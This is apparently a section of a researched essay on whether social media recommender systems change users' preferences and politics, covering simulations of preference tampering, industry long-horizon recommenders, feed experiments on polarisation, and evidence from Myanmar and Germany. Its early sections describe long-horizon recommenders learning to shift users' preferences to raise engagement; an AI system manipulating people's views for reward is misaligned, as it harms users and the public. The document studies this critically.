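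### Penalising unwanted changes

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked how a company could detect such behaviour before releasing a recommender. Their method trains a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. The model infers users' preferences and predicts how a new recommender would change them. The method then measures how far those changes depart from "safe shifts", meaning changes the designers are willing to trust. The two proposed benchmarks are the preferences users started with and the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. Designers can then penalise a recommender during training for moving users' preferences too far from either.

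They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. The simulated users chose less randomly when their preferences lay in certain regions, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift their preferences there. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were to users, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random choice |
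|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement (first column). But by the standards users started with, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The myopic (short-horizon) recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

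The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and his co-authors describe as a slight loss. Few companies would voluntarily accept a drop that large. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, regard even a 0.02 per cent gain in user retention as highly significant, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025).

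A real company would also have to rely on the model's estimates of people's preferences. In the simulation, these estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too high for the worst one, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender. Its estimated total across the three measures was 8.91, compared with an actual total of 6.33.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to treating the effects of random recommendations as natural. People welcome some changes in their tastes. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and would welcome a recommender that brought this about. They argue that a system can separate welcome changes from manipulation only if it has information about people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. Their criticism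 of the benchmark seems right, but using meta-preferences does not fully solve the problem because, as they admit, a recommender might change those too.

Carroll and his co-authors set up the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive, and they wrote that the degree to which manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice "has yet to be measured". This is much more cautious than the passage Russell had published three years earlier.

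### Whether the effects are too small to learn

One objection is that changing what people want is hard. Any gain from it may be too small to distinguish from noise, or much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

An effect is "small" in the 30-post example if it raises the later click rate by less than about 2.6 per cent. Replacing the first left-wing post with a right-wing one cuts the chance of a click from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, an expected loss of 0.3 clicks. The other 29 posts would have yielded 11.6 clicks, so the opposing post increases total clicks only if it raises the later click rate by more than 0.3 ÷ 11.6. The example assumed a 10 per cent rise, which is why tampering gained so many clicks. Below the threshold, a long-horizon learner should not try to change this user, since in this example further opposing posts don't increase the total if the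 first one doesn't.

The threshold depends mostly on how long the effect lasts. The first post has to raise the click rate by 15 per cent if the effect wears off after five posts, but by only a quarter of one per cent if it persists for 300. Discounting also raises the threshold. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.9 for a music recommender, and with that factor the threshold over 30 posts rises from 2.6 to 8.7 per cent.

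It seems unlikely that one disagreeable post makes the average person 2.6 per cent keener on their own side's posts for the rest of the day. A lasting effect of 0.25 per cent is more plausible. Some recommendations must exceed even the higher thresholds. Someone who discovers a good podcast, for example, may listen to fifty episodes. A long-horizon recommender would learn to introduce users to things like that first, and most people would consider this good service.

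Noise is the weaker part of the objection, at least for a company that runs experiments. If users were all alike and their clicks independent, a test with about 1,200 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.6 per cent rise over 29 posts. Real users vary, so the test would need more people, but large platforms have enough. The Kuaishou study enrolled a fifth of the users of the company's short-video feed and detected a rise of 0.021 per cent in weekly retention.

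A recommender that has to learn the effect by itself has a harder task, because it must determine which of hundreds of earlier posts brought the user back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Signals that a user has returned are sparse and arrive late, and any one recommendation is only partly responsible for the return. A recommender's owners may therefore be able to find effects that are too small for it to discover in ordinary use.

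### How far ahead real recommenders look

The simulations are several years old and platforms have since changed their methods, but myopic training is still common. Matveev's team at the Russian company VK writes that the models that gather candidate items typically learn to predict the next item, which does not directly optimise long-term satisfaction. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says platforms commonly show whatever has the highest predicted chance of brief engagement. X's published formula is also myopic because it scores predicted responses to a single post, although X's engineers may set the weights with longer-term results in mind.

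Some of the largest platforms use long-horizon recommenders. YouTube had one by 2019, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) it only influenced which videos entered the ranking process and did not determine the final page. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a system, fully launched at Kuaishou, that learns to shorten the time before users next open the app, with no fixed limit on how far ahead it optimises.

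YouTube's later system is the best documented. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explicitly formulates it as a Markov decision process, and YouTube launched it on the site's watch page, home page and Shorts. For each video, the system estimates how much more future reward the platform will collect if the user clicks on it than if they leave the page. The reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch. But the estimate doesn't distinguish a user who comes back because the video was useful from one who comes back because it changed their opinions, so in Krueger's terms the incentive to change users is no longer hidden.

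Two features limit what YouTube's system could learn. It trains on the past few days of behaviour, so it cannot directly learn about a payoff that takes months. It also assumes that future reward depends only on the video a user clicks. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the opposing posts had most of their effect without being clicked, and YouTube's system would attribute none of that effect to them. The system could still learn to favour videos that change the people who do click.

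Most other recent systems have shorter horizons or use substitutes for long-term reward. *RecoMind* (2025) counts rewards only within the current session. Pinterest credits a recommendation for saves, downloads and similar actions later in the session, with less credit the more steps later they occur. It does this because its analysts found that users who engage this deeply tend to return sooner. Netflix wants its new ranker to serve members' long-term satisfaction, and pursues this by weighting training examples according to several reward signals, as described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026). *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) calls long-term optimisation the industry's "next frontier", which suggests that much of the industry does not yet do it.

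A recommender can draw on years of a user's history and still choose each video for its immediate reward, so using a long history does not show that it optimises for long-term reward. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025) describes a model at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that reads up to 10,000 of a user's past actions to help predict what the user will do next.

The published results give some reason to doubt that tampering increases engagement very much. In the worked example it raised clicks by half. If real users were so easy to exploit, platforms that switched to long-horizon learning should have seen enormous gains. YouTube's first version improved its main measure by 0.21 per cent, and a later refinement added 0.66 per cent. Pinterest's reward for deeper sessions raised weekly users by about 0.1 per cent. *RecoMind* is an exception, with a 15.8 per cent increase in videos watched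 for at least ten seconds, but within one session this is more likely to come from a better sequence of videos than from changed convictions. The comparison isn't conclusive, because most of these tests lasted only weeks and the platforms had already tuned their older systems through years of experiments.

Long experiments in industry support the same conclusion. Kasirzadeh and Evans's strategy would look like a loss at first and a gain later. Most of the experts in Sigerson's workshop thought such reversals were rare, and in 95 per cent of 200 Netflix tests, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as those after two months. This evidence is indirect, because companies presumably don't test plans to polarise their users. Several of the known reversals, however, have favoured better content. When Facebook removed some of its quality safeguards, including those against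 clickbait, for one group of users, that group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months. Making every recommender myopic to prevent tampering would therefore remove one commercial reason to suppress clickbait.

Pinterest has openly trained a recommender to broaden its users' interests. It doubled the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with an item unlike their established interests, because its engineers believe that people with more uses for the site stay longer. The share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18 per cent. This case differs greatly from Russell's example, because the engineers chose the goal and were trying to broaden users' interests, not change their politics. But it does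 show that a platform can measure a change in its users' interests, reward it and get slightly more of it.

None of these papers reports whether a recommender changed anyone's political views, and none makes the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define tampering. A platform could approximate that comparison by training two versions of its recommender, one to maximise both immediate and later rewards and the other only immediate ones, and checking whether they show different political posts to similar users. It would then have to ask those users about their political views.

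## What field experiments found about feeds and political attitudes

To test whether feeds change political views, academic researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users and then surveyed them. The choice must be random because people with strong opinions seek out different posts, so comparing heavy and light users would mix the feed's effects with existing differences between the users. These experiments can show whether feeds change people's views, but not whether a recommender has learned to change them, because a feed optimised for clicks could change views as a by-product and produce the same survey answers.

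### How researchers measure affective polarisation

Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The usual tool is a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate how warm they feel towards Democrats and Republicans from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

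In the United States, the average gap rose from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or 0.6 degrees a year. Almost all of the rise came from people growing colder towards the other party, according to a review by the economist Cunningham (2023). The gap does not measure opinions on policy. Someone can move to the right on immigration without liking Democrats any less.

To compare surveys that ask different questions, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. In 1978, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap was about 23 degrees, so an effect of 0.03 would be about 0.7 degrees, slightly more than the gap's average yearly rise. "No detectable effect" means that any effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

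### The main experiments

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta let outside academics experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave volunteers a chronological feed. A companion paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), tested the effect of removing reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

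Researchers have since found ways to work without a platform's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use a particular setting on X (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Others have used browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues varied the number of hostile political posts (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024) and published their results in *Science* in 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five new rankings on three platforms (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

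| Experiment | Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest posts first | Three months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | Three months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | A third less like-minded content | Three months | None detected |
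| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Algorithm turned on or off | Seven weeks | None detected, but turning it on moved some policy views to the right |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | Ten days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Six months | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower |

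### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw a very different mix of posts. More of the posts were political or came from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

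Removing reshares cut the proportion of political news in Facebook feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent, according to the science news service Scimex. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook puts people in echo chambers, where they hear only from their own side. The median American user got 50 per cent of their feed from like-minded sources and 15 per cent from the other side. Only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. In an experiment with 23,377 people, the researchers reduced the average like-minded share from 54 per cent to 36 per cent. Politically neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones did, and people became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts that remained.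 None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

The researchers offer several explanations. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, and people also learn about politics from television and friends. Opinions are hard to change during a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have had a larger effect. Changing feeds for three months also could not reveal the effects of years of earlier use.

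Later papers from the same project reported similar results. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed about 70 per cent of the content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

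Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies the spread of misinformation, calls that last experiment good science but warns against reading too much into it. He explains in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a participant saw on Facebook each day. It also counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it at least twice. Exposure was very uneven, and for the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, such sources supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups. The experiment found no effect on the heaviest consumers either, but its estimates for them are less precise.

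### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the 2020 experiments, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues were comparing with a chronological one, but the researchers did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

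The original paper had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. *Science* published the criticism and an editorial that accepted that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

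The criticism probably makes the finding about misinformation smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the measures lowered the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm without them would still have shown about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures began almost halfway through the experiment.

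It is less clear how the emergency measures affected the findings on attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw less abuse but more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, and the measures widened the difference in untrustworthy content. If both kinds of content polarise people, the two differences could have cancelled out. In the other Facebook experiments, the measures presumably affected both groups, so the researchers were testing changes to a feed that was already calmer than usual.

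Meta has nevertheless cited the research as evidence that its platforms influence polarisation less than many people assume, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers. But they did not control the platform, and outsiders still don't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

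### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment only took people off the algorithmic feed. X lets users choose an algorithmic or a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using the chronological one, so the researchers could also measure the effect of turning the algorithm on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for an average of seven weeks.

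The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they had started with.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
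| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes from turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none from turning it off were. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification. Opinions shifted mostly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats.

Only about 1,200 people were in the comparison that tested turning the algorithm on, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain. For the Trump question, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The evidence is firmer for an index of all the questions on policy and current events, which shifted 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Turning the algorithm off had no effect in a comparison of about 3,800 people, so a small sample can't explain that result.

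The accounts that users followed while the algorithm was on could explain this. In this experiment, political activists wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 22 per cent of those in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 11 per cent of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 27 per cent of those in the chronological feed. If the algorithm shows a user posts by a conservative activist and the user follows that activist, the activist's posts will still appear after the user switches to the chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from everyone the user follows.

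To check this, the researchers looked at participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had never switched. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that these posts changed people's minds.

People who had chosen the chronological feed might also respond differently. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The algorithmic feed is also X's default, so many of these people had probably used it before. If its influence lasts, some of it was already present in both groups, and the experiment measured only what seven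 more weeks added.

The researchers also cite a 2018 experiment that reported lower political polarisation among people paid to leave Facebook. Leaving removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm. Cunningham points out that about half of the reported effect came from a question about whether people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party. The effect on affective polarisation itself was not significant, so the experiment supports the explanation less than it first appears to.

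X's algorithm could have produced these results without deliberately favouring conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that it promoted whatever was engaging, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. Earlier research found a similar tilt on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

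### Changing how much hostility people see

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and Piccardi and colleagues wanted to change only the amount of political hostility. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

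The 1,256 participants used X as normal for three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some of them and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Compared with their control groups, participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17), so either result alone would be weak evidence. The two together are stronger evidence because reducing and increasing hostile posts moved attitudes in opposite directions.

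One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its controls and the other only 23 per cent more, yet the two groups' feelings changed by about the same amount. Adding a hostile post may therefore do more harm than removing one does good, but the confidence intervals are too wide to settle this. Nyhan and colleagues suspected a similar asymmetry for like-minded content.

The researchers estimate that each change was about as large as the rise in hostility between the American parties over three years. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so the results do not show whether the changes would last. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, says the effects could fade or compound.

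That headline overstates the result. The experiment showed that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, regardless of how the posts got into the feed. X's algorithm adds to polarisation only if it shows people more hostile posts than they would otherwise see, and Milli's audit suggests that it did in early 2023. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts in general got more than other posts. Ranking by engagement may therefore show people more hostile posts partly because it shows them more political posts.

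Stray and colleagues tested whether a platform could keep up such an improvement. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension reordered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 people, apart from a control group. It used one of five rankings for each person:

- One moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts.
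- A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Together, the rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, which is part of the index, narrowed by 1.5 degrees as people became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Each of the five rankings was estimated to reduce polarisation, but only two of the effects were statistically significant individually. Adding news lowered the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and moving constructive posts up and outrage down lowered it by 0.042.

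The combined result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but about one in twenty tests of a change with no effect would be too, and the team had planned to test ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues had already found a change of similar size with different participants and a different way of choosing posts, which makes the result more believable.

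Participants spent about 19 seconds a day longer on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, so a less polarising feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, and the ranking that added news, which reduced polarisation the most, also worsened their experience the most. The researchers detected no change in well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

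### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from describing results as "an effect" or "no effect". Cunningham notes that the margin of error on affective polarisation in the 2020 experiments was about 0.03 standard deviations. An effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected in most of them, though Nyhan and colleagues put the smallest effect they could detect at 0.019.

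The experiments also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts down based on who had published them, regardless of content, so people saw only about one fewer uncivil post a day. In the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, the average participant looked at 158 posts a day, about 11 per cent of them hostile, so cutting hostile posts by 91 per cent removed roughly 15 a day. The teams defined hostility differently, but a gap of more than tenfold probably explains much of the difference in their results.

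Posts on X are more often political than posts on Facebook, so an experiment on X can change more of the political content people see. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. They recruited only people who used X at least several times a month, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political. The effects would probably be smaller among people who rarely open the app or who use it to follow football.

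People may also hold some opinions more loosely than others. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party build up over many years, while someone may have only a vague view of a criminal investigation in last week's news. This would explain why X's algorithm changed opinions on policy and current events but not affective polarisation.

The length of the experiments explains much less. At the ten-day experiment's rate of two degrees a week, people would have warmed to the other party by more than 50 degrees in six months. The six-month experiment found a change of 1.5 degrees in the gap. The rankings were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that these effects appear quickly and then level off.

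### What experiments on individuals miss

All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. A politician who has learned that insults spread well on X will not stop posting them because a few hundred people see a different feed. The insults also reach both the treatment and control groups through television, newspapers and friends. If feeds have made politics nastier for everyone, comparing the two groups cannot reveal that effect because both have experienced it.

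A survey of X users also cannot measure how the platform affects people who don't use it. Only about a fifth of American adults use X, but Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, observes in the Science Media Centre Spain article that journalists and politicians use it heavily and carry what they find there into the news and parliamentary debates.

Stray and colleagues expect that a platform changing everyone's feed would reduce polarisation more than their extension did. Less polarised people share posts that are less polarising, which their friends then see, and creators might write more constructively if the feed rewarded it. The extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These expectations are reasonable, but creators don't always adapt as designers hope. Facebook's 2018 attempt to reward conversation led some European parties, by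 their own account, to attack their opponents more.

### Whether small effects matter

Cunningham argues that small effects in these experiments are compatible with a large overall effect of social media. The 2020 experiments changed part of individual users' feeds for a few months, after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. He guesses that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. If the true effect in the experiments was 0.03 standard deviations, near the upper limit of what the 2020 results allow, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter to a half of the rise in American affective polarisation since 1978.

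This calculation gives something close to a maximum, since the 2020 results are also compatible with no effect and the multiplier is a rough guess. Part of the multiplier allows for years of exposure, but effects appeared to level off between ten days and six months, which gives some reason to doubt that effects on individuals keep growing for years.

Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of political polarisation in the United States, which had been rising for some 20 years before social media appeared. Other countries show no consistent rise. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew fastest among the Americans least likely to use the internet. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan material. This is good evidence that feeds did not cause all of the long rise, but the figures on internet use stop in 2012, so they are little help in judging the effect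 of feeds since then.

The effects on opinion are harder to dismiss than those on affective polarisation. A shift of 5.5 points on the Trump investigations in seven weeks is substantial, and X can change its ranking for tens of millions of Americans at once. But the 5.5 points can't be applied to all of them, because the effect appeared only among people who had previously used the chronological feed. About three-quarters of participants were already on the algorithmic feed, and seven weeks without it did not measurably reverse any effect it had had on their views.

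The experiments give little reason to think that reordering the feed would noticeably change how existing Facebook users feel about the other party. Russell and Harris's larger claims about democracy could still be true, but most of the damage would then have to come through politicians, journalists and other people's behaviour, which none of these experiments measured.

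## Evidence of harm to whole societies

If feeds have damaged whole societies, some of the damage should appear in violence, elections and government, where it cannot be measured by surveying individual users. But such damage would not prove that ranking caused it. If a man attacks a refugee hostel after reading a false story on Facebook, a friend may have sent him the story, moderators may have failed to remove it, or the recommender may have put it at the top of his feed. Changing the ranking could have prevented the attack only in the last case.

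### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against a social media feed concerns violence in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State. The forces killed thousands of people, raped women and girls, and burned down hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2018 that senior officers in Myanmar should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. In March, its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had told journalists that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar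 Crisis* (2018). The September report was more cautious and called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence.

The claim that ranking fuelled the violence comes mainly from Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which drew on interviews and on the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Chris Sidoti, one of the UN mission's three members, told Amnesty that the mission had had no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Amnesty's main evidence about them comes from several years and places:

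| Evidence | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Activists noticed that stickers meant to counter hate speech made hateful posts more prominent | 2014 | Myanmar |
| Internal research found that recommendations led to 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups | 2016 | Germany |
| An aid worker recalled that the most hateful comments were the most prominent | 2017 | Myanmar |
| Employees wrote that optimising for engagement helped hate speech to flourish | 2019 | Worldwide |
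| Autoplay supplied over 70 per cent of the views of an anti-Rohingya monk's video | 2020 | Myanmar |

The stickers and the aid worker's account are the only evidence from Myanmar before or during the atrocities. Facebook had released the stickers so that users could answer hateful posts with a message of peace. Activists concluded that the algorithm counted each sticker as engagement and showed the hateful post to more people. Their conclusion fits what is known about engagement ranking, but they had no access to the ranking scores.

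The figure for the monk's video is less striking when compared with video viewing in Myanmar overall. According to the same internal document, autoplay accounted for 53 per cent of all the time people there spent watching videos. The comparison is rough, because the first figure measures views and the second measures viewing time. Facebook certainly promoted the video, although it had banned the monk, U Wirathu, two years earlier. But it may not have promoted it much more than videos in general.

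Facebook's other failures are better documented. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. One post called a human rights defender a traitor, and people commenting on it demanded his death. The UN mission reported the post to Facebook, which replied four times that it broke none of its rules. The army had hundreds of people running fake accounts and celebrity pages. Its commander's official page had more than 1.3 million followers by the end of 2017. A chronological feed would also have shown those followers his posts.

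Facebook also paid some of the people who spread the hatred. Its Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar in 2016, gave publishers more advertising revenue as their clicks and views rose. Legitimate news outlets ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, found clickbait sites claiming that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques, and told Amnesty that some of the owners ran them purely as businesses. Ranking probably mattered too, because a site that earns money from clicks does best by publishing whatever the feed promotes, but many of these sites would have had no reason to exist without the payments.

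Connecting the posts with the killings is harder still. The UN mission named the army as the main perpetrator and found coordination that was possible only under a single command. Soldiers following orders don't need Facebook to identify their targets. The army had been emptying villages in other parts of the country since the 1960s, and the exclusion of the Rohingya from national life began in the same decade. Facebook could still have contributed by hardening soldiers, stirring up civilian mobs or building support for the campaign. Rio describes that support as overwhelming, but concedes that it is difficult to tie the events in Rakhine to individual posts.

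Amnesty supports this step with a study of the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Killings were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hate propaganda than in villages that could not. This is good evidence that propaganda can increase mass violence. But a radio station has no recommendation algorithm, so propaganda can evidently have this effect without one.

Meta (then called Facebook) has admitted less about its role in Myanmar than people often suppose. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, accepted on the company's behalf that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook thereby admitted failing to prevent misuse, but the statement does not mention ranking as a cause. Most of the remedies concerned moderation, including 99 new reviewers who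 spoke the country's languages. But Facebook also said it would show suspected violent or dehumanising posts to fewer people while moderators checked them, which makes sense only if how widely posts spread affects the danger.

The non-profit consultancy BSR based its assessment on interviews with 60 people in Myanmar and with Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR linked posts to offline violence but called the relationship "not fully understood". When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, the company said litigation prevented it from answering.

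Amnesty writes that its analysis "leaves little room for doubt" that Meta contributed substantially to the harm. That is a reasonable conclusion about the company as a whole, since activists had visited its headquarters and explicitly warned it about genocide. The evidence also makes it likely that Meta's ranking of content contributed, but does not show how much.

### Hate crime in Germany and Russia

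Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Myanmar in 2017 without Facebook, but technical faults have briefly cut off access to it in other places. Müller and Schwarz used such faults in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019) to study 3,335 attacks and other incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017. Two-thirds were damage to refugee housing, and the rest included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.

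The two economists tracked 4,466 German municipalities for 111 weeks. They measured hostility to refugees by counting the weekly posts about them on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks on refugees rose more in places where a larger share of the population used the page. This alone does not show that Facebook contributed, since people in these places may react more strongly to the same news on television. But the extra rise disappeared during nationwide Facebook outages and in places that lost their internet connection.

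Some further checks support a causal reading. The result held when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by the number of local people on the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread with fans of every political persuasion. The link also weakened in weeks when other events, such as the European football championship, reduced news coverage of refugees. AfD posts about the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

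The outages are weaker evidence than they first appear. National outages occurred in only about nine of the 111 weeks. Local outages affected roughly 300 municipality-weeks. An average municipality had one attack every three years, so only about two attacks would have been expected in those 300 even with the internet working, though more if the outages hit larger towns. Müller and Schwarz wrote in their 2019 abstract that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but they dropped that phrase from the abstract of the journal version (2021).

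An outage also removes everything on Facebook at once, including private messages, groups and friends' posts, so these results reflect the platform as a whole, not just its ranking. Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads hatred that has other sources, and do not claim that it creates attacks "out of thin air".

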